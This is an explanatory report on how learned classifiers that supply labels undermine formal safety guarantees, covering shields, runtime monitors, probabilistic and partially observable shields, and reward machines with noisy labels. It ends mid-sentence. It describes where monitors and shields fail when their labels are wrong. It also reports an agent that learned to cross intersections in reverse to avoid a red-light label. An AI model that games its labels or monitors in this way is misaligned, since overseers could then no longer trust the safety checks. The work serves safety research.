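# Learned Perception and Labeling Functions in AI Systems with Formal Safety Guarantees

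## What a formal guarantee covers and where the learned classifier enters

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will never do something its designers have defined as bad in a logical language. Engineers have produced such proofs for operating systems, compilers and aircraft controllers. Some researchers now want them for AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data and which nobody can check by reading the code. Every such proof is about symbols, such as "collision" or "harm". In most AI systems, a trained classifier supplies these symbols by turning camera images or text into yes-or-no statements, and the proof does not cover the classifier. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how often, and in what way, the classifier gets the symbols wrong.

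Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements and must never hit a person. At each moment, the *state* of the world includes the robot's position and speed and the position of everyone nearby, including a child standing behind a parked van. The robot's computer receives only an *observation*, perhaps one camera frame and one laser scan, which shows the van but not the child.

A *predicate*, also called an atomic proposition, is a basic yes-or-no statement about the state, such as "collision" or "person in path". The *labeling function*, L, takes a state s and returns the set of predicates that are true in it. If the pavement ahead is clear, L(s) is the empty set; if a man steps in front of the robot, L(s) is {person in path}. As the robot drives, the world passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and L turns them into a sequence of sets, L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, called the *trace*.

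A *temporal specification* is a formula about how the predicates may change along a trace. It is usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G p ("always p") holds if p is true at every position of the trace, and X p ("next p") holds if p is true one step later. The robot's rule is G ¬collision, "always not collision". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a *safety* specification, such as this one, as a rule for which any trace that breaks it has already done so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A safety specification can also depend on earlier steps, as in the paper's example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened.

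Designers can state the requirement with the predicate "collision", but it is a poor basis for meeting the requirement because it becomes true only when the robot has hit someone. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. The designers therefore need predicates that become true earlier, and a rule such as G(person in path → X stopped), which means that whenever a person is in the path, the robot is at a standstill one step later.

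A bumper switch can detect a collision fairly well, but no switch detects "person in path", and nobody knows how to write a rule for which arrangements of pixels contain a person. Engineers therefore train a model on labeled examples and use its output in place of L's. L is a function of the state and is correct by definition, while this *learned labeler*, L̂, estimates the label from an observation and can be wrong. The van with a child behind it and the van with nobody behind it may produce the same camera frame, in which case no labeler using only that frame can be right both times.

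Set side by side, what the proof delivers and what the public wants look like this:

- The proof shows that L̂(o₀), L̂(o₁), L̂(o₂), … satisfies the formula.
- Safety on the pavement means that L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … satisfies it.

The second statement follows from the first if L̂(oₜ) = L(sₜ) at every step t. The result is therefore a *conditional guarantee*, a proven statement that holds only if its assumptions hold. A step where the two labels differ is a *grounding error*. The robot doesn't need full agreement. Under the stopping rule, a phantom pedestrian only delays the robot by a few seconds, but the protection is lost if the labeler reports a real pedestrian as empty pavement (a *missed hazard*) or reports "stopped" while the robot is still rolling. Which errors matter depends on where the mislabeled predicate appears in the formula.

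The theorem in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper has this form, with the condition in its set-up. It shows that the sequence of labels and actions always belongs to the set that the specification allows, where a function f assigns labels to states. The agent observes the state itself at each step, so the paper does not consider mistaken labels. That is reasonable for a theorem about control, but anyone who later replaces f with a camera and a neural network is assuming that the labels are correct, which the theorem does not establish.

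Several kinds of machinery use these labels. A *shield* blocks actions that could lead to a violation of a temporal specification. It sits either before the controller, offering it only safe actions, or after it, replacing unsafe choices. A *runtime monitor* reads the running system's labels and reports whether the specification still holds. On the robot, it could raise an alarm the first time a step labeled "person in path" was not followed by a stop, but it would not choose the robot's actions. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions, for instance how far the robot rolls after braking and how fast pedestrians walk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a verifier to prove that an AI system satisfies a safety specification relative to such a model.

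### Three gaps between the proof and the pavement

A flawless proof can leave an injured pedestrian in more than one way, and it helps to keep the ways apart.

The formula may not capture what its designers intended. Suppose they define "collision" as contact between the robot's body and a person. If the robot brakes hard across a cycle lane and a cyclist swerves around it and crashes, the specification still holds because the robot touched no one. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a program for factoring a number C, with the specification that it produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves the program correct, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither answer may equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14, which also meets its specification.

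The model of the dynamics can be wrong. If the designers assume that the robot stops within half a metre, but it slides for a metre and a half on wet leaves, it can hit a pedestrian even though the formula is correct and the labeler detected her in time. Alshiekh and colleagues state this dependence on the model explicitly. In their proof, the specification can fail only after the environment does something that their abstraction of it rules out.

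The labels can also be wrong. For example, a man crouches beside a litter bin to tie his shoelace, the classifier reports no person in the path, and the shield lets the robot drive on. The formula and the braking model are correct, and the proof is still valid, but it applies to a trace in which the man does not appear. From here on, this report covers only failures of this kind.

The borders between these gaps are not sharp. If a robot fails to detect someone lying under a blanket, one could blame the classifier or blame the designers for never settling what counts as a person in view. "Harm" is harder still because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed, and then there is no agreed L for a labeler to match. The gaps also differ in how one closes them. A colleague can read a formula and object to it. For the dynamics, an engineer can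 measure braking on wet leaves and then assume something worse than the worst measurement. This kind of caution is much harder to apply to labels, since a fully cautious labeler would always report a person in the path, and a robot that obeyed it would never move.

### The older argument about proofs and the world

This problem predates neural networks. Smith opened his paper for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war with an incident of October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. People stopped the alarm from going further, partly because the system was new and partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have caught the error.

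Smith bases his argument on a diagram with three boxes, for the computer, the world, and a model between them. The model is the simplified version of the world that the designers used to write both the program and the specification. A proof of correctness links the program to the specification, and both are written in terms of the model. He thought computer scientists should therefore call the result "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness". He wrote that there was no theory of the link between the model and the world, and simulation doesn't supply one because it also runs inside the model. Smith correctly treats the moonrise incident as a failure of the model. In the vocabulary of predicates, it was also a grounding error, because the label "missiles" was on when there were no missiles. The error was a false alarm rather than a missed hazard, and it happened without machine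 learning.

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger version of this argument in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that algorithms are suitable subjects for deductive proof because they are logical structures, but programs are not, because they are causal models of those structures. A running program is a physical process, and we learn what physical processes do from experience. Fetzer therefore concluded that guaranteeing a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing against the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that one can in principle find out every consequence of executing a program from its text, by pure deduction.

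Ten researchers responded furiously in the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had more or less promised one. He also denied having called verification useless. He claimed that conclusive proof does not apply to physical systems, that the methods which do apply to them are inconclusive, and that nobody should pursue one kind of method believing it to be the other.

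The most useful reply came from the logician Jon Barwise, whose *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) accepts most of Fetzer's premise but not his pessimism. Barwise argued that theorems in applied mathematics are about a mathematical model, and that people use other evidence to judge whether the model fits the thing it represents. Astronomers and physicists work this way, and he thought program verification could too. He warned against the Fallacy of Identification, his name for mistaking the model for the thing itself. He was far less optimistic about the correctness of a whole computer system than about that of a program, because a system also needs a reliable model of its surroundings and users. He wrote that modeling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" compared with modeling the user.

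The mathematician Richard Dudley later wrote in to complain that Barwise had misquoted Hoare, who had said that one can deduce the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment." Barwise had left out that last phrase. He accepted the correction but pointed out that "environment" is ambiguous, since it can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical stand-in for them. In a robot with a camera, the learned labeler connects the two by turning images of the surroundings into labels that the mathematical model can use.

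Engineers today mostly hold Barwise's position. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says that Fetzer's argument works only against the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. He notes that in practice the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with proofs for all its functions, still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, timing, and whether the interface is the intended one.

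The psychologist Stevan Harnad treated the gap between symbols and the world as a problem of meaning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each symbol leads to more symbols, never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought the standard reply, that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way with sensors as peripherals, badly underrated the job, because picking out the objects that a symbol refers to is most of the difficulty. He wrote that grounding is, strictly, a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. A delivery robot can manage without understanding "person", provided it applies the label when a person is present.

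Harnad's remedy makes a guarantee difficult. He proposed to ground the elementary symbols in learned detectors, probably neural networks, trained with feedback to find the features that separate members of a category from whatever they might be confused with. Compound symbols then inherit their grounding, so someone who can recognize horses and stripes can recognize a zebra from the description "striped horse" alone. A learned labeler works much like this, and its compound predicates also inherit errors. If the detector for "person" fails, "person in path" fails with it. Harnad also noted that such a network resolves only the confusions in the sample it has encountered, and resolves them provisionally.

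The standard reply, to prove things about the model and test the model separately, applies to learned labelers only to the extent that the separate test does. Barwise had two reasons for optimism that seem weaker here. The first was that people have built computers and understand them well, so their models of computers are good. People also build classifiers, but nobody can state in ordinary terms the rule by which a classifier tells a person from a litter bin. The second was that if the world is continuous enough, nearly true premises give nearly true conclusions. But a predicate is either true or false, and a single missed person is enough to falsify a claim that something always holds.

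Testing also has limits, as Paulson concedes for software in general. A motorist can predict from a short drive how a car will manage a hill, but he says a computer system is more like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that any empirical evaluation assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive in use. Ten thousand photographs of summer pavements can give a decent estimate of how often the robot's labeler misses a pedestrian in summer, but a much poorer one for the first morning of snow, when pedestrians are wearing hoods and snow covers the kerb.

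## What a shield or runtime monitor proves, and what it assumes

A shield has to block an action before the formula is violated, so an engineer cannot build one from the formula alone. The robot's rule G(person in path → X stopped) does not specify how fast the robot may travel on an empty pavement, which depends on how quickly it can stop and how suddenly people can appear. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore combine the formula with a rough description of the environment and compute the shield in advance by solving a game.

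### How engineers build a shield

The construction first translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states, some of which count as unsafe. At each step of the run, the automaton reads the current labels and the action taken, then updates its state. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton never enters an unsafe state. For the rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds, the states record how long the valve has been open.

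The engineers also write an *abstraction* of the environment, a second automaton over the same labels and actions that describes how the environment can respond. It can be coarse and contains no probabilities, but it must include every response that can actually occur.

They then run the two automata side by side, so that each state of the combined machine pairs one state from each, and treat the result as a game. On each turn the environment picks the labels, the system picks an action, and the machine moves. The system loses if the formula's automaton enters an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the environment cannot force a loss. The shield allows the actions that keep the game inside this region and blocks the rest.

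Suppose the robot has three speeds (still, slow and fast), and each action changes its speed by at most one level. In the abstraction, a person can step into the path at any moment. After merging combinations that have the same future, four states remain: one for each speed, and a "broken" state, which the robot enters if it is moving one step after the label "person in path".

To find the winning region, start with the three unbroken states and delete the hopeless ones. If a person appears while the robot is going fast, even braking only brings it down to slow, which breaks the rule, so "fast" has to go. From "slow" the robot can always brake to a standstill, and from "still" it can stay where it is. Nothing more needs deleting, and the shield looks like this:

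| State | When the label is "clear" | When the label is "person in path" |
|---|---|---|
| Still | hold or accelerate | hold |
| Slow | hold or brake | brake |
| Fast | outside the winning region, never reached | outside the winning region, never reached |
| Broken | outside the winning region, never reached | outside the winning region, never reached |

The shield stops the robot from going fast even when nobody is in sight. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if it would have a nonzero chance of breaking the rule in some environment that fits the abstraction. A designer who wants a faster robot has to add an assumption to the abstraction, for example that nobody covers the last ten metres to the robot's path in under two seconds. The proof then also depends on that assumption and on a labeler that can recognize people ten metres away.

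The same procedure works on larger problems. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The combined machine has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six more litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close.

The shield provably keeps the label trace within the formula and always leaves at least one action available, but both results depend on the environment matching the abstraction. Suppose the robot brakes from slow, and at the next step the speed label still reads "slow", which the abstraction rules out. The system then wins the game, because it only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such positions into one "paradise state", from which the system can no longer lose. A shield built exactly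 this way allows every action once the abstraction is violated, so a sensible engineer would add an emergency stop there. The construction responds the same way whether the robot slid on wet leaves or the speed reading was faulty.

The game cannot detect a missed pedestrian. Its abstraction lets people come and go at any step, so it accepts every possible sequence of "clear" and "person in path", whether or not the labels are correct.

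The paper's experiments avoid this problem. In *Seaquest*, a submarine video game, the learning agent saw only screen images, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. In a driving experiment, the researchers used the car's exact position to calculate whether a wall was within 60 pixels. The shielded agents never broke the safety rules in either experiment. This is good evidence that the game-solving works, but it doesn't show that a shield would work with camera input.

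### Allowing a small risk

The game treats the environment as an opponent who will do the worst thing possible. If engineers know how likely each outcome is, they can allow actions that carry a small risk. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, describe the system as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. They define the risk of an action over a lookahead of k steps as

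σ(s, a) = min over π of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Pr(unsafe within k steps from s′, following π),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and π is a policy, a rule for choosing later actions. In words, σ is the chance of disaster if the agent takes a now and behaves as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows a if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a threshold that the designers choose.

The theorem assumes that the agent always knows its true state, starts in a state with at least one allowed action, and never reaches a *stuck* state, which is not itself unsafe but has no allowed action. Under these assumptions, the agent's chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, however it chooses among the allowed actions.

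An allowed action has at least a 1 − λ chance of leading to a safe state. Because there are no stuck states, that state also has an allowed action, so the same bound applies to the next step. The chance of staying safe for n steps is therefore at least (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1 and n = 30 steps, (0.9)³⁰ is about 0.04, so the theorem only guarantees that the chance of disaster is at most 0.96. With λ = 0.01 the bound is 0.26, and getting it below 0.05 requires a λ of about 0.0017. These figures are for an agent with perfect perception.

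A particular system may be much safer than this upper bound suggests, but Scarbro and colleagues show that no better bound holds in general. Their example has one action that is perfectly safe and another that leads to disaster with probability λ. For instance, the robot at a kerb might be able to wait forever or cross with a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist, and face the same choice after each crossing. The shield rates every crossing as if the robot would wait forever afterwards, so it allows them all, and a robot that crosses thirty times has a 96% chance of hitting someone. A longer lookahead doesn't change this, because the safest continuation is always to wait.

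Earlier probabilistic shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. They always allow at least one action, but they cannot bound the risk of a whole run, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. A fixed threshold makes such a bound possible but creates stuck states. The paper includes a system in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Scarbro and colleagues think this is tolerable where the machine can stop or hand over to a human, and suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning.

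The theorem does not apply to an agent that estimates its state with a neural network. Scarbro and colleagues also built a shield for that case, which allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in a predicted set (covered in a later section). They left bounding this shield's risk over a whole run to future work.

### What a monitor does instead

A runtime monitor for a safety rule needs only the safety automaton, not an abstraction of the environment or a game. At each step it reads the labels and the action, moves the automaton to its next state, and raises an alarm if that state is unsafe. It doesn't choose or block actions.

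If the labels are right, an alarm proves that the robot broke the safety rule, because nothing it does later can undo the violation. No alarm means only that the robot hasn't broken the rule yet. A monitor for "always not collision" raises its alarm at the collision. The stopping rule is more useful to monitor because the alarm comes when the robot fails to stop, possibly before it touches anyone. Whether someone can act on the alarm in time depends on reaction times and braking distances, which a proof that the monitor reads the trace correctly doesn't cover. Connecting the alarm to the brakes creates a crude shield, and proving that the shield works requires a model of the robot's motion.

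Papers use "shield" and "runtime monitor" loosely. For instance, Scarbro and colleagues describe a shield that stays active during operation as a run-time monitor. The difference matters because the two need different assumptions. The middle column of the table lists the assumptions about labels.

| Construction | Assumptions about labels | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a safety game (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Every label matches the true state at every step | The abstraction includes everything the environment can do; the machine carries out the chosen action |
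| Probabilistic shield (Scarbro and colleagues) | The agent knows its exact state at every step | The transition probabilities are right; the start is safe; the agent meets no stuck states |
| Runtime monitor | Every label in the trace is correct | None for judging the trace; for preventing harm, someone must respond in time |

All three also assume that the designers wrote down the rule they meant. A monitor assumes the least and guarantees the least, but it needs correct labels as much as a shield does. This is also true of monitors that read the text and tool calls of language-model agents. The probabilistic shield needs the most from perception because it assigns risks to whole states, so the agent has to know where it is as well as whether someone is in its path.

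### Shields for agents that cannot see the state

Better training cannot help when the observation doesn't determine the label, as with the child behind the parked van. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for such situations. Its model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent never receives the true state s, only an observation z with probability O(z|s).

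Their shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states that fit what the agent has done and observed so far. After each action, the shield collects every state that could follow from a state in the set and drops those that could not have produced the new observation. This update depends on which transitions and observations are possible, but not on how likely they are. A set is winning if some policy starting from it will, with probability 1, avoid the bad states and reach the goal. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is winning.

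Near the van, the set contains a state with a child behind the van and a state with nobody there. The shield would block the robot from driving past at speed, but could let it creep forward until its camera can see into the gap. Similarly, in one of the paper's test problems, the agent had to escape from a faster robot and could scan the whole grid instead of moving. The agent scanned when the shield blocked two of its moves.

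Carr and colleagues prove that an agent that follows such a shield avoids the bad states with probability 1. Reaching the goal requires a further condition, roughly that the agent keeps trying every allowed action. For avoidance, the model may contain transitions that never happen in reality, provided it contains all those that do. However, the theorems require the model to have the same observation function O as the real system.

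The researchers tested the shields on six grid-world problems with five learning algorithms. With REINFORCE, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and shielded agents never broke it. When the researchers abruptly switched the shield off during training, the average was 1,867. Giving the agent the set of possible states without the shield was not enough to keep it safe, because the set summarizes the past but doesn't identify which actions are dangerous next. The shields met the theorem's guarantee in these tests, but the researchers had written the observation function themselves.

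This method is much harder to apply to a classifier. Suppose the observation is the classifier's output, and a state with a person ahead can produce "clear" once in a million frames. Then even a hundred "clear" frames in a row do not remove that state from the set of possible states. If the abstraction lets people appear at any moment, the shield never allows the robot to drive. If the designers leave the miss out of the model, the robot can drive, but the set may not contain the true state and the theorem no longer applies. Test data cannot show that the miss probability is exactly zero. Even 10,000 photographs without a miss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

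### Why a sensor model for a camera is hard to get

Keeping the probabilities would address this, but designers would then need O(z|s) for camera images. They would have to model how each position on the pavement looks in every kind of light and weather, with any objects that might be in view. Scarbro and colleagues consider this kind of modeling infeasible in practice. Their experiments use a small robot in place of a taxiing aircraft, and each of its 240 by 320 pixel color images contains 230,400 numbers.

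A newer approach, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), treats the surroundings, the camera and the network as one black box, without modeling the image itself. It estimates Z(o|s), the probability that the network outputs o when the true state is s, by counting outputs on labeled examples. Counts are unreliable for rare combinations of state and output, which should include missed pedestrians, so the paper replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval.

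Their shield starts from one built for perfect perception. It allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield would allow that action with at least a chosen probability under every distribution over the true state that is compatible with the intervals and the history so far. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds if the true error rates lie inside the intervals. They intend the method as a middle way between trusting the estimated rates completely, which they found too optimistic, and using the shield of Carr and colleagues, which they call sound but possibly too conservative to be usable.

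In tests on four simulated problems, the new shield and its variants were safer than the existing methods they were compared with. The version with the proof was practical only for the smaller models. The variant that can handle larger models relies on sampling and doesn't have the same proof. The intervals hold only for conditions like those in the labeled examples.

### Letting the network supply the probabilities

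Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, need neither a model of images nor a full model of the environment. A trained network looks at the image and outputs a probability for each fact that matters to safety, such as 0.8 for "ghost on the left" in a version of Pacman. A short logic program contains the safety rules, for example that moving left causes a crash if there is a ghost on the left. Together they give P(safe|s, a), the probability that action a is safe. The shield then adjusts the agent's policy π:

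π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a) / P_π(safe|s),

where the denominator is the policy's average safety and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one of the paper's small programs, an agent plans to stay put with probability 0.2, go left with probability 0.6 and go right with probability 0.2. The network assigns probability 0.8 to a ghost on the left and 0.1 to one on the right. By these estimates, staying is certainly safe, going left is safe with probability 0.2 and going right is safe with probability 0.9, so the policy's average safety is 0.5. The shield changes the probabilities of staying, going left and going right to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, which raises the average safety to 0.77. Going left, the most dangerous move, is now less likely but still possible.

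Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. However, the theorem measures safety with the same P that the shield uses. Suppose there is a ghost on the left, but the network swaps the two sides, giving a probability of 0.1 for a ghost on the left and 0.8 for one on the right. The adjustment then raises the probability of going left from 0.6 to 0.69. The theorem still holds because safety computed from the network's outputs has increased, but the agent is now more likely to run into the ghost.

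The result applies outside the program only if an output of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. The program also treats the facts as independent. But fog or a smear on the camera lens can hide several obstacles at once, and the program would then underestimate the chance of missing all of them.

In the paper's three games, with detectors supplying the probabilities, the method led to 51% fewer violations than training without a shield and about 25% fewer than a shield that rounded every probability to 0 or 1, which suggests that keeping the uncertainty helps. Many violations remained. In the one-ghost version of Pacman, the published figures work out to roughly 4,500 over 600,000 training steps, compared with about 6,400 for the unshielded agent. The number was the same when the shield had perfect sensors, so bad labels were not the main problem there. The safety program looked only two steps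 ahead and had no model of how the ghosts move.

The perception task in these experiments is also easy, because the images are simple pictures of stars, fires and race tracks. The researchers trained the detectors on 2,000 to 3,000 computer-generated images, until their accuracy was above 99% on a validation set of 100. Even a detector that gets all 100 right could, at 95% confidence, still be wrong on about 3% of such images.

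## The ways a label can be wrong

As with the phantom pedestrian, the damage from a label error depends on the formula. Two rules serve for comparison. The first is "always not collision", where "collision" now covers doors and furniture as well as people. The second is an ordered task, "get approval, then enter", in which the delivery robot needs the concierge's approval before it carries a parcel into a block of flats. In logic, the ordered rule is ¬entered W approved. The operator W ("weak until") means that "entered" stays false until "approved" becomes true, or forever if approval never comes.

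Each rule has a safety automaton. The collision automaton has two states, "fine" and "broken", and a single "collision" label moves it permanently to "broken". The approval automaton starts in "waiting". The label "approved" moves it to "cleared", where it stays, and "entered" moves it from "waiting" to "broken".

| Error | "Always not collision" | "Get approval, then enter" |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | The robot hits a glass door and the monitor stays silent | The labeler reports "approved" though nobody approved, and the robot may enter |
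| False alarm | One phantom bump marks the whole run as a violation | The labeler misses a real approval, and the robot waits |
| Wrong class | The labeler takes the bump against the door for a bump over the sill | A resident's nod counts as the concierge's |
| Flicker between frames | One "collision" frame breaks the rule, whether the bump is real or not | One "approved" frame clears the robot for good |
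| Late label | The alarm comes after further damage | Two labels with different delays can swap places |
| No clear right label | The robot brushes a curtain | The concierge sighs and says "if you must" |

Missing a collision and detecting an approval that was never given both count as missed hazards. Engineers who want to be cautious often tune a detector to fire on weak evidence. This reduces the dangerous errors for "collision" but increases them for "approved", so the robot enters more buildings without permission.

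Confusing two classes does no harm if the formula treats them alike. A robot that stops for cyclists and pedestrians under the same rule still stops when its labeler mistakes one for the other. But if the robot predicts that cyclists will continue along the cycle lane and pedestrians will cross it, the same mistake produces a wrong prediction.

Flicker matters because neither automaton averages over frames. If a real bump lasts ten frames, the monitor detects it even if the labeler misses nine of them, but a single frame with a false bump label also triggers the monitor. The usual remedy is to accept a label only after several frames agree, which reduces flicker but adds delay. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and waits for five frames, at ten frames per second, travels 75 centimetres before it reacts.

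Delay can also change the order in which events appear. Suppose a door switch reports "entered" immediately, while speech recognition takes two seconds to report "approved". If a robot gets permission and enters right away, it appears to have entered first, and the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If "entered" is the slow label instead, a robot that enters without permission and receives it a second later can produce a trace that shows no violation.

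### When nobody can say what the right label is

A curtain drags across a robot's lid as the robot goes through a doorway. Whether this is a collision depends on what people mean by "collision", but the labeling function L has to return yes or no. Treating L as correct by definition only helps once someone has decided what L should return for curtains.

An engineer can define a collision by convention, for instance as any contact with a force above ten newtons. The predicate is then precise, but it may exclude a nudge against a pram and include contact with a heavy curtain, so the formula rules out something slightly different from what people intended. Without a convention, the people who label the training examples decide case by case and will sometimes disagree. The labeling function's measured accuracy then depends on whose labels the testers treat as true.

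Even with a sharp threshold, cases close to it are hard to label. In one simulation in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024), a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and a pillar counted as reached within a set distance. The estimates were least certain when the car stayed near that distance. The trained car could avoid the problem by driving closer, until it had clearly reached the pillar. An agent can often do this when its task is to make a predicate true. But to keep "collision" clearly false, it has to stay well away from anything it might touch, which it cannot do if it has to deliver the parcel to someone behind the curtain.

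### How one wrong label outlasts the mistake

A shield or monitor tracks its automaton with the update

q̂ₜ₊₁ = δ(q̂ₜ, L̂(oₜ)),

where q̂ₜ is the tracked state and δ is the automaton's transition function. Each new state depends on the old one, so an error in the old state can carry over even when the new label is correct. Here is the approval task with a single grounding error, showing the states after each step:

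| Step | Event | True label | Reported label | True state | Tracked state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot waits at the desk | none | none | waiting | waiting |
| 2 | The concierge waves to a neighbour | none | approved | waiting | cleared |
| 3 | The robot rolls to the inner door | none | none | waiting | cleared |
| 4 | The robot enters | entered | entered | broken | cleared |

The labeler is wrong at one of the four steps, but the tracked state is wrong at three. The label is correct at step 4, when the robot breaks the rule.

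Later labels repair such an error only if one of them moves the true state and the tracked state to the same state. Under the stopping rule for people in the path, the next correct label does this unless the robot has already broken the rule, because the automaton records only whether somebody was in the path one step ago. No transition leads out of "cleared", so a false approval lasts for the rest of the run. A missed approval is less serious, because the concierge can repeat it.

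Designers can shorten the automaton's memory, for example by letting an approval lapse after thirty seconds or by making the robot ask for approval again at the inner door. Each reset removes old errors, but it also changes the rule and creates another opportunity for a labeling error.

### Reward machines with noisy labels

Much of the experimental evidence on this drift comes from reward machines. A *reward machine* is an automaton over predicates. Like a safety automaton, it changes state as it reads the labels, but each transition also gives a numerical reward. Researchers use reward machines to train agents by trial and error on tasks where the reward depends on what happened earlier. The approval task becomes a reward machine if entering from "cleared" gives a reward of 1 and entering from "waiting" gives 0 and ends the run.

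*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) illustrates the drift with a mining robot that has to dig up gold in one of the four right-most squares of a grid and carry it to a depot at the bottom left. The reward machine starts in state u₀, moves to u₁ on "gold", and gives a reward of 1 if "depot" becomes true while it is in u₁. Visiting the depot ends the episode either way. If the labeler mistakes a worthless mineral for gold, the tracked state moves to u₁, and the robot heads for the depot and fails. It may identify the depot and every square on the way correctly, but those labels carry no information about gold.

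The 2024 paper adds numbers to this example. The robot knows its position but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it has a probability of gold for each square. For one square that contains pyrite, that probability is 0.6. A method the paper calls Naive rounds each probability to yes or no, so after one dig on that square, the robot treats the gold as certain.

Keeping the probabilities looks like the obvious repair. *Independent belief updating* tracks a probability ũ for every state of the machine:

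ũₜ(u) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(u′) · Mₜ(σ), summed over all u′ and σ with δ(u′, σ) = u.

Here σ is a possible set of true predicates and Mₜ(σ) is the probability the labeler gives it at step t. On a square with a 0.3 probability of gold, the computed probability of having found gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k. The true probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig on that square yields gold or none does.

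Later evidence cannot lower the probability again. Li and colleagues prove this with a world that stays in one of two equally likely hidden states. A predicate A holds in only one of them, and the machine moves to u₁ once A holds. The agent's first observation reveals nothing, so the probability of u₁ should be 0.5, and the method can get this right. The next observation reveals that A is false, so the probability should fall to 0. But the machine has no transition out of u₁, so the method's estimate cannot fall below 0.5, however good the labeler is.

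Their own method, *temporal dependency modelling*, trains a network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history. They compared the three methods in four simulated environments: the mine, the coloured pillars, a road with a traffic light, and a kitchen with chores. In all but the mine, the labelers were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. The errors came from the networks and from what the agents could not see.

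Rounding produced dangerous behaviour at the traffic light. The agent had to drive through an intersection to fetch a package and come back, with only a forward-facing camera. It could not see the light when it reversed through. Because the light was red less than half the time, the rounded label was then "did not run a red light", and the agent learned to cross in reverse whatever the colour.

Belief updating avoided this but failed on the kitchen task. Each chore had a one-third chance of already being done, and the agent could not check from outside the kitchen. The method treated each step outside as a new, independent one-third chance, so its estimated probability that a chore had been done rose to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. The agent wandered outside the kitchen and never cleaned it.

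Temporal dependency modelling did about as well as an agent with the true labels in all four environments, while an agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. The method needs training data that contain the true state of the reward machine at every step, and engineers need a new model for each new reward machine. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the data to learn, and in a safety rule these are likely to include the violations.

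### Learning the machine from noisy labels

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, which needs neither perfect labels in training nor a hand-written reward machine. As the agent trains, Prob-IRM samples possible label sequences from each noisy run and searches for a small machine that explains most of them. The agent still has to know for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

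They tested it in OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent had to bring coffee to the office, bring coffee and mail, or visit four locations in order. The researchers set the noise through the probability that a sensor's positive report is correct, which can be much lower than the sensor's accuracy suggests. An example in the extended paper, by Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, explains why. A sensor detects 99% of coffee machines and stays silent on 99% of other squares. Only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, so when the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is

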